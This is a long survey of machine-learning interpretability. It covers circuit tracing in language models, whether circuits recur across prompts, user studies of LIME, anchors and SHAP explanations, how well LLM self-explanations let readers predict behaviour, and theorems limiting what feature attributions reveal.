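To add 36 and 59, Haiku used several paths at once. In one path, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5, which gave the last digit. Other paths estimated the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, not the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6. In the global weights, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and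 so on, which is the general version of the last-digit path.

The structure of the model even supports a claim about addition that doesn't depend on sampling prompts. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, and each number contributes a fixed amount to its input h. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4),

because each side adds up the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature will therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, which explains why the model needs intermediate features such as "6 + 9".

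Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run every prompt in the domain and see exactly when each feature is active. Even here, Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes when they looked only at examples from ordinary text, such as mistaking a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. For most other behaviour there is no complete list of prompts, and the researchers found the global connections mostly difficult to understand. One exception was a set of features for harmful requests, which received input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

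Features can also be too specific to support general claims. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features from larger transcoders tended to be even more specific. Diagrams of two prompts might therefore both have a box labelled "say 'during'" even though the boxes contain different features. The label reflects a person's judgement that the features play the same role, so a recurring label is not evidence that the model repeats the same step.

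### What the case studies establish

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to study nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), took this as a hint that the model generalises. The finding directly covers only one prompt and its translations, so it doesn't establish how much of the model's other multilingual behaviour works this way.

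Haiku also plans ahead when it writes poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was already active before the second line began, and changing the feature altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same behaviour in the Qwen-3 family of open models. To count as planning, a feature for a future word had to cause the model to produce that word and also shape the words before it.

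They found that some language models plan over short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Among the models whose circuits they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often chose the wrong article, but multiplying the corresponding features by five made "an" much more likely.

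Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 985 first lines of rhyming couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often had features for the rhyme before reaching it. But even in the largest models, these features had little effect on the words leading up to the rhyme. This result shows that a mechanism found in one language model can be largely missing from others that perform the same task. It doesn't contradict the finding about Haiku, which is a different model.

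### Do circuits persist across prompts?

Several studies in 2026 directly tested whether a language model uses the same circuit on different prompts for the same task. Many of them use a standard exercise in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". Swapping the first two names doesn't change the answer, but *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found small differences between the circuits for the two name orders in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

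*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco et al., 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly and groups the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. An average over all the prompts would have mixed the two groups. Franco and colleagues also found that, in a multilingual model, some signals used in this task were shared between languages and others were specific to one.

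Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, object that two circuits can look different and still do the same job. They point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group also works on prompts from the other. Their experiment used a simpler task, in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency ranges and a mixture. With five models and three samples of words for each condition, this gave 75 circuits.

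The circuits differed between common and rare words, but circuits from two samples in the same frequency range also differed. In the largest model, the average overlap (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.385 within a frequency range and 0.366 between ranges. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.385 share about 56% of their connections. Most of the variation therefore came from the search for circuits, which has to choose between interchangeable connections.

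To test what these differences do, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found only for one range, such as rare words. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the range they came from. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found separate circuits for the two rules.

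The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for common words reached 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits for rare words reached 92.1% on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. They did not study circuits made of features, so their results don't show whether two different attribution graphs can also be samples of the same mechanism.

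Similar circuits can be misleading too, because their similarity can depend on the size of the parts compared. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. Each example's circuit was the 10% of parts that an automatic estimate ranked as most important, and the task's circuit was every part that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this with large components (attention heads and whole MLPs) and again with individual MLP neurons. The typical share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

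The components recurred across tasks as well as across examples. Removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. The number of MLPs in the component circuits helps explain this overlap. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, has 234 components, 26 of them MLPs. Its circuits had about 24 components, and on average between 20 and 24 of these were MLPs, whatever the task. Circuits that contain most of the model's MLPs will be similar for nearly any prompt.

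Li and Subramani also built circuits for the same model from sparse autoencoder features. In the table, "reuse" is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The last column shows how much more accuracy on a task falls when that task's circuit is removed than when another task's is, as a percentage of the task's normal accuracy.

| Parts of the circuit | Reuse across examples | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
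|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features were closer to neurons than to components. Addition had the most feature reuse, at 41%, which fits the relative success of global weights on that task. In the task with names, removing the 256 features shared by at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the shared features encode the sentence's wording, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

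Low reuse of this kind doesn't rule out a general mechanism. A rule such as "repeat the name that appears only once" could use different features for Mary and for John and still be one rule. It wouldn't appear in a list of recurring features, so someone would have to recognise the pattern across the separate graphs. The circuit found also depends on the method. Li and Subramani estimated importance in two ways, and the resulting component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Under one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. They tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

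Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They compared two ways of asking for the same thing, instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" and lists of examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task, such as a head that produced words like "cities" for this one. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

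A head counted if it had even one matching word among its top ten on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. This is a low threshold, so two styles can share a head that is inactive on most prompts. Transplanting activations gave stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' output on one style of prompt and inserted it into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style the activations came from, but activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

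Other researchers had found that function vectors, a different internal representation of the task, come from mostly separate heads depending on whether the task is given by instructions or by examples. A model can therefore have both shared and separate steps for the same task. A shared head also doesn't always do the same thing, since the head that produced "cities" in the capitals task produced "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. Franco and colleagues likewise found that the same head could carry different signals for different sentence patterns while keeping its general role. Transplanting activations or testing a circuit on new prompts therefore gives better evidence of a common mechanism than counting the parts that two circuits share.

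Ameisen and colleagues say circuit research aims to find interpretable units whose connections hold globally, and acknowledge that their own graphs are valid only locally. Some methods are designed from the start to find parts that don't depend on the prompt. Parameter decomposition, which Shi and colleagues include in their survey, splits a trained model's weights into components, so the parts are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that such methods had shown initial success in small-scale settings. Another approach is to train a model with most of its weights set to zero, so that each unit has few connections and people can read them directly. This avoids fitting a substitute model, but it produces a new model rather than explaining one already in use. With either approach, someone still has to work out what each part does and which parts matter on which inputs.

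## What people infer from explanations of single cases

People draw general conclusions from local explanations, whether or not the explanations support them. Researchers usually test these conclusions by asking people to predict the model's outputs for new inputs.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The paper that introduced LIME reports a well-known success. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, deliberately choosing wolves with snow behind them and huskies without. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

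"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photos with LIME explanations. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

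Nearly all the students reached a correct general conclusion from ten cases. This was easy because the classifier's whole rule fits in a sentence and the students already knew that snow isn't part of a wolf. Twelve of them had also worked out the rule from the two mistakes before they saw any explanation. No control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

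Another experiment in the same paper shows that people can use explanations without understanding the whole model. Online workers with no training in machine learning saw ten explanations of the classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and marked words it shouldn't use. They only had to recognise words that have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without the marked words and showed the new explanations to other workers. Three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and made the classifier much more accurate on web pages from outside the dataset.

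### Knowing when to answer

In their 2018 study of anchors, which are rules that state where they apply, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict the outputs of two models. The students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One model predicted whether people had high incomes, and the other predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and anchors for the other.

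The students first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. The instructions were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right when they answered | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right when they answered |
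|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

Students who had seen an anchor were usually right when they predicted the model's behaviour, but they made predictions much less often. For reoffending, multiplying the two columns gives the rough share of all cases that students predicted correctly, which was about 53% without explanations and 24% after one anchor. The share they predicted wrongly fell from about 11% to less than 1%.

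The danger of an explanation that doesn't state where it applies was clearest in a third task, where a model answered questions about a photo. For one photo, seeing a LIME explanation raised the share of questions students answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, but their accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. With an anchor, they answered 31.9% and got 93.0% of those right.

When asked afterwards, 24 of the 26 students thought they would be more accurate with anchors. The other two thought they would do better with LIME, but they had also been more accurate with anchors.

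### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain everyday devices and natural phenomena.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. They supervised 40 participants by video call and had 107 online workers do the study alone. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI. The model was a random forest that used seven features to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, with each cell coloured according to its SHAP value. They could load other sets of 16 and invent applicants to see what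 the model would predict.

After exploring the table, participants explained in writing how the model worked and then took a test. In six questions they placed an applicant's predicted risk in one of five bands, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would give about 6/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.9 correct answers out of eight. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Their wrong answers were often close. They missed by about one band on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

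Participants also rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The online group's average rose from 4.33 before they saw any explanations to 4.75 afterwards. It was 4.63 after the test, then fell to 3.64 when they saw their results. The supervised group's average fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write an explanation, and it ended at 3.73.

These results show that people's self-ratings are a poor guide to how well they can predict a model, but not that SHAP caused most of the overconfidence. The online group rated themselves 4.33 after seeing only the model's predictions, and 0.42 higher after seeing the explanations. Nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether SHAP improved their predictions, or by how much.

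Six participants described their thinking aloud, which gives some idea of what went wrong. They noticed that features interacted but often misjudged how much. One mistake was to combine a few remembered cases into a rule, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and miss that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some found it hard to decide whether an unusual case was an exception or a sign of a general pattern. Chromik and colleagues concluded that participants understood the explanations of individual applicants but struggled to judge how representative they were.

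### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

When a language model explains an answer in words, the explanation often sounds like a general rule. For example, a model might say that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of such expectations called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation of one answer lets people predict the model's answers to related questions.

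For each explanation, language models wrote a set of related questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't. If C* is the set that remains, the explanation's precision is

precision = (number of questions in C* where the model gives the implied answer) / |C*|.

A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in C* differ more from each other. An explanation can therefore be precise about a narrow range of questions, or general but often wrong.

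Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of between 77% and 84% on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork, but then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision was between 85% and 93%, but GPT-4 replaced the human judges.

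The precision of an explanation was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found it (about 0.01), while different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict. Precision was also almost uncorrelated with generality.

Precision alone doesn't show how much an explanation helped, because people might have guessed many of the answers without it. To get a baseline, later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), usually ask for a prediction both before and after showing the explanation. Longer outputs need a looser test because, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, an explanation may let a reader predict that a news summary will mention the main event, but not how the model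 will word it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the before-and-after test with 28 people. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

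Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply directly to the follow-up question. They could also distract people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous. When a follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people had no basis for predicting the model's answer.

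### When other models make the predictions

Larger studies use language models as readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most questions described a person and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each follow-up question described a similar case that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answers to the follow-up questions with and without the explanation.

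The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. If A₀ is accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it, this is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 25%, because that is a quarter of the possible improvement. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Perfect prediction was impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest achievable score was about 78%, and its explanations reached 36%.

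Much of this benefit doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and about nine-tenths of the improvement remained. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. The drop was statistically significant for all five model families, so a model's own explanations do contain something extra.

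The average also hides some serious failures. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained the choice by a principle of avoiding active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Across all the models, explanations achieved only 6% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

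In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a negative result for explanations drawn from inside the model. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

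A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the conversation and could use one of three tools for reading the first model's activations. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, lists the active features, and the other two describe activations in words. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

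The tools usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers didn't let the predictor experiment on the model, because that would have come close to giving it the answer, so the result doesn't cover methods that test causes by changing activations.

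The same kind of tool had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an investigator to find it. Researchers had also planted the flaw in the husky classifier. Success with planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to whether explanations help with behaviour that arises naturally.

The mixed results for language models may also depend on the predictor. In Hong and Roth's tests with language models as judges, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge needed less help. Mayne and colleagues did not use the strongest predictors available, while Karvonen and colleagues used leading models.

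It is also unclear whether results from model predictors apply to people. Hong and Roth gave some of the same questions to people and to a model judge, and the model made the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they tested the narrower task of judging what an explanation implies.

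### Stated regions and additional cases

The anchors study gives the best evidence that people benefit from knowing where an explanation applies. But anchors, unlike LIME explanations, are also short rules that require no arithmetic, and students took about half as long to use them on the income model. Students could have been more accurate with anchors because they knew where the rules applied or because the rules were simpler.

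Simulated users help separate the two, since a computer has no trouble with arithmetic. In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated someone who applies each LIME explanation to every new input. The simulated user's predictions matched the model's between 66% and 81% of the time, depending on the dataset and model, while anchors were right at least 93% of the time where they applied. The researchers then had the simulated user apply LIME only when the surrogate's prediction was confident enough. With the right threshold, LIME became as accurate as anchors, and it covered more inputs than anchors in some cases and fewer in others. This suggests that limiting where an explanation is applied matters more than its form. But a real user couldn't have found these thresholds, because the researchers set them using the model's answers on the test data.

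Stating the region where an explanation applies doesn't always help people. After seeing two explanations of the income model, students using LIME were slightly more accurate than those using anchors (89.9% against 87.4%) and answered more often.

The evidence on seeing more cases is also mixed. With a second anchor, students answered more often for both models but somewhat less accurately. A second LIME explanation raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.9% on the income model but lowered it from 98.1% to 72.9% on the reoffending model. One possible reason is that a reader with two sets of weights has to decide which set applies to a new person. Only about 13 students saw each kind of explanation for each model, so chance may also have contributed.

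Choosing the cases well can make a large difference, at least for simulated users. On the reoffending data, an average anchor for one of the models covered about 5% of people, but ten anchors chosen to cover as many people as possible together covered about half. The participants in Chromik and colleagues' study could look at as many loan applications as they liked, but did only a little better than guessing. Some of them wanted the system to group similar applicants and show examples of how features interact.

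Practice with feedback might help more than additional explanations. Chromik and colleagues showed participants the right answers at the end of their procedure, and 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group said the procedure helped them judge their own understanding. One participant said that repeating it would lead to a much better understanding, but the study had only one round. Karvonen and colleagues gave language models repeated practice by training them on the measured effects of many prompt edits. The models became better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from a different source.

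## Which general claims local explanations can support

A bank that uses local explanations to say something general about its loan model is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Each explanation is faithful near the input it explains.
2. The explained inputs represent the inputs that the claim is about.
3. The explanations agree, or vary in a way that someone has worked out.
4. The claim concerns something that this kind of explanation can express.

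If all four premises are true, the bank can conclude that the claim holds in general. For example, if postcode gets a SHAP value of zero for each of 300 randomly chosen applicants, the bank might conclude that its model doesn't use postcode. But any one of the premises can be false here while the others look true, and even faithfulness is harder to ensure than it seems.

### How little one attribution fixes

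At the input (0.8, 0.5), the product x1·x2 and the sum 0.25·x1 + 0.4·x2 both return 0.4, and SHAP gives each feature 0.2 in both cases. At (−0.8, 0.5), the product returns −0.4 and the sum returns 0. Someone who had only the explanation at the first input couldn't predict the output at the second, or even the effect of a small change at the first. Raising x1 by 0.1 there adds 0.05 to the product but 0.025 to the sum.

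These two functions were chosen to make the point, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions for an input x add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set of comparison inputs.
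- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns what users can learn from methods that have both properties, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) wrongly describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist.

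The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output. That average depends on the whole function, so we can choose any behaviour near x and adjust the function further away until the attribution has the value we want. In the table, the feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the explained input is 0.5, and all three models have an average output of zero.

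| Model | Formula below 0 | Formula from 0 up | Output at 0.5 | SHAP value at 0.5 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| B | 1 + 3x | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |
| C | 0.5 + 2x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |

Linearity extends this to models with many features, because each feature's function can be adjusted separately.

The theorem requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include functions like B and C, which combine any behaviour of interest near x with straight pieces further out. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. If a model is known to be linear, the attributions do reveal the direction of each effect. The theorem also requires the baseline to include some inputs outside the neighbourhood of x, which it nearly always does.

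Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Any rule for deciding has two success rates, one for rising models and one for falling models, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two rates add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin achieves 50% and 50%, and always answering "rising" achieves 100% and 0%, so no rule is guaranteed to beat a guess. This is because models A and B have the same attribution, so a rule based only on the attribution answers "rising" with the same probability for both. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near x.

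### Recourse, spurious features and direct queries

This matters for two common uses of explanations. One is recourse, telling people what to change to get a different decision. If a rejected applicant's income has an attribution of 0.5, the applicant can't tell whether to raise or lower the income figure, since models A and B require opposite changes. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark that affects a model's output on an X-ray. Model C has a large attribution for a feature with no effect nearby, while model A has an attribution of zero at x = 0 even though its output rises there as fast as anywhere else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

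The theorem is about worst cases, so SHAP may still work on networks trained in the ordinary way. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this possibility in two ways. The first uses a very simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, x² − x is rising at x = 1, but its output there is zero, which is below its average over the baseline, so the attribution is negative.

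They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For each explained input, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at giving the right direction for recourse and at picking out the features that mattered. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

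The theorem doesn't apply to LIME and slopes because they aren't complete, so they can do better. The slope always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But how small the change must be depends on the model, and users often care about larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs it concerns. If the output is known to change no faster than a certain rate, any sizeable effect must show up over a range of inputs, and enough random queries will find it. In their example, the question is whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this works best for narrow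 questions. After such queries, most of the evidence about nearby inputs comes from the queries, not the SHAP values.

### Whether more explanations help

A second explanation separates the product from the sum. At (−0.8, 0.5), the SHAP values are −0.2 and −0.2 for the product, but −0.2 and 0.2 for the sum. Explaining more inputs rules out more candidates in this way, though even many explanations may not leave only one.

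The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers one explained input. Günther and colleagues had already shown that a user learns nothing new from a finite number of slopes if the model is known only to be differentiable. They extend this result to other explanations. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the model's prediction alone would allow. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative. A deep tree can always match every explanation by having different outputs in tiny regions that contain none of the inputs the user asks about.

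The same is true if the user knows that the model is additive, with a tree of any depth for each feature. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ten explanations of an additive model with 30 features determine its output for 10³⁰ inputs, because all those inputs reuse feature values from the ten explained ones. A new applicant will usually have an income that no explanation covered, and since the tree for income can have any depth, its output could jump at that value.

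SHAP explanations become informative when the model's complexity has a known limit, such as a maximum depth for a decision tree. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can contain only a limited number of exceptions. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. They consider informativeness necessary for an explanation to be useful, but not sufficient.

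Their definition is strict because it counts a pattern as ruled out only if the pattern is impossible. Take an anchor that covers 10% of applicants and is right for 99% of them. By their definition, it is uninformative about trees of any depth, since the exceptions could be exactly the applicants the user asks about. But someone who knows the 99% figure can predict the decision for a randomly chosen applicant the anchor covers and rarely be wrong. The theorem rules out deductions from a finite set of explanations, but not estimates like this one. Günther and colleagues leave to future work what many explanations can establish with high probability.

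### Which inputs count as representative

The right sample depends on the claim. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises animals, whose explanations could reasonably ignore marsupials if people use it in North America but not in Australia.

With SHAP, even explaining every real input may not be enough, because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Suppose a bank has four branches, each serving two neighbouring districts. Branch 1 serves districts 1 and 2, branch 2 serves 2 and 3, branch 3 serves 3 and 4, and branch 4 serves 4 and 1. Applicants are spread evenly over these eight combinations. For real applicants, the district alone determines the model's score, which is 1 for districts 1 and 3 and −1 for districts 2 and 4. On the eight combinations that never occur, the model returns −3 for districts 1 and 3 and 3 for districts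 2 and 4.

Take an applicant from district 1 at branch 1. SHAP works with four averages:

- With nothing fixed, the average score is 0.
- With only the district fixed, SHAP pairs it with all four branches. The scores are 1, −3, −3 and 1, which average −1.
- With only the branch fixed, the scores are 1, −1, −3 and 3, which average 0.
- With both fixed, the score is 1.

Adding the district first changes the average by −1, and adding it second changes it by 1. Its SHAP value is the mean of these changes, zero, so the branch gets all the credit. By symmetry, the same happens for every real applicant. A bank that explained all of them would therefore conclude that district never matters, even though it is the only feature that does.

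*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a similar case with data arranged in a ring. It also shows how to fix the problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. If the bank does this, every district can appear with every branch. Half the rows in the example then contain combinations that never occur in the original data, and in those rows the district has a SHAP value of 2 or −2. Its mean absolute SHAP value therefore rises from 0 to 1.

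They prove that a feature has no effect on any of these combinations if and only if its SHAP value is zero on all of them. They also prove that a feature has little influence on the predictions if its mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is small. This second result also holds for KernelSHAP, the standard way of approximating SHAP values, however poor the approximation is.

Pooling local explanations can support a general claim about a feature's overall influence, even for a complicated model. But the method can overstate that influence. A feature that changes the model's output only for impossible combinations of values will look important on the shuffled data, although the bank could safely ignore it.

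### Agreement between explanations

Explanations that agree are not necessarily independent evidence for a general claim, because the method may make them agree. For example, SHAP values for the product function agree at (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.5), even though raising a feature has opposite effects at these two points. Explanations may also agree because the sample misses the people for whom a feature matters. A better test is whether the explanation of one input predicts the model's output at another. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity measures this for nearby inputs.

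Explanations that differ can be more useful than ones that agree. For the product function, the slope with respect to x1 always equals x2. A reader who notices this in a few explanations might guess that the model multiplies x1 by x2, then test the guess against the model's output on 100 random inputs. If they match every time, the reader can be 95% confident that the guess is wrong on less than 3% of inputs. This holds regardless of how many slopes the reader saw or how accurate they were, because the reader used them only to form the guess and tested it on new inputs.

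### What a list of features can't express

A list with one number per feature can't capture some facts about a model, even if the person choosing the numbers knows the model perfectly. Suppose we start from the input (0, 0) and insert features of (0.8, 0.5) into the product function. Inserting either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and inserting both raises it to 0.4. An accurate list would need a 0 for each feature, but the two numbers would also have to add up to 0.4. Whatever numbers we choose, the absolute errors for the three possible insertions add up to at least 0.4. SHAP's values of 0.2 and 0.2 reach that minimum, and so do two zeros.

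*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for larger functions. It proves a lower bound on the total insertion error for a sum of two products that share some features, and calculates that the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper attributes the difficulty to correlated features, but the proof relies on the function multiplying the features together and assumes nothing about correlations in the data.

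The total covers every possible subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so the exponential growth is less alarming than it sounds. With 30 yes-or-no features, a list of zeros has a tiny average error because it is exactly right for all but 2,047 of about a billion subsets. But it explains nothing, because those 2,047 are the only subsets on which the function is nonzero.

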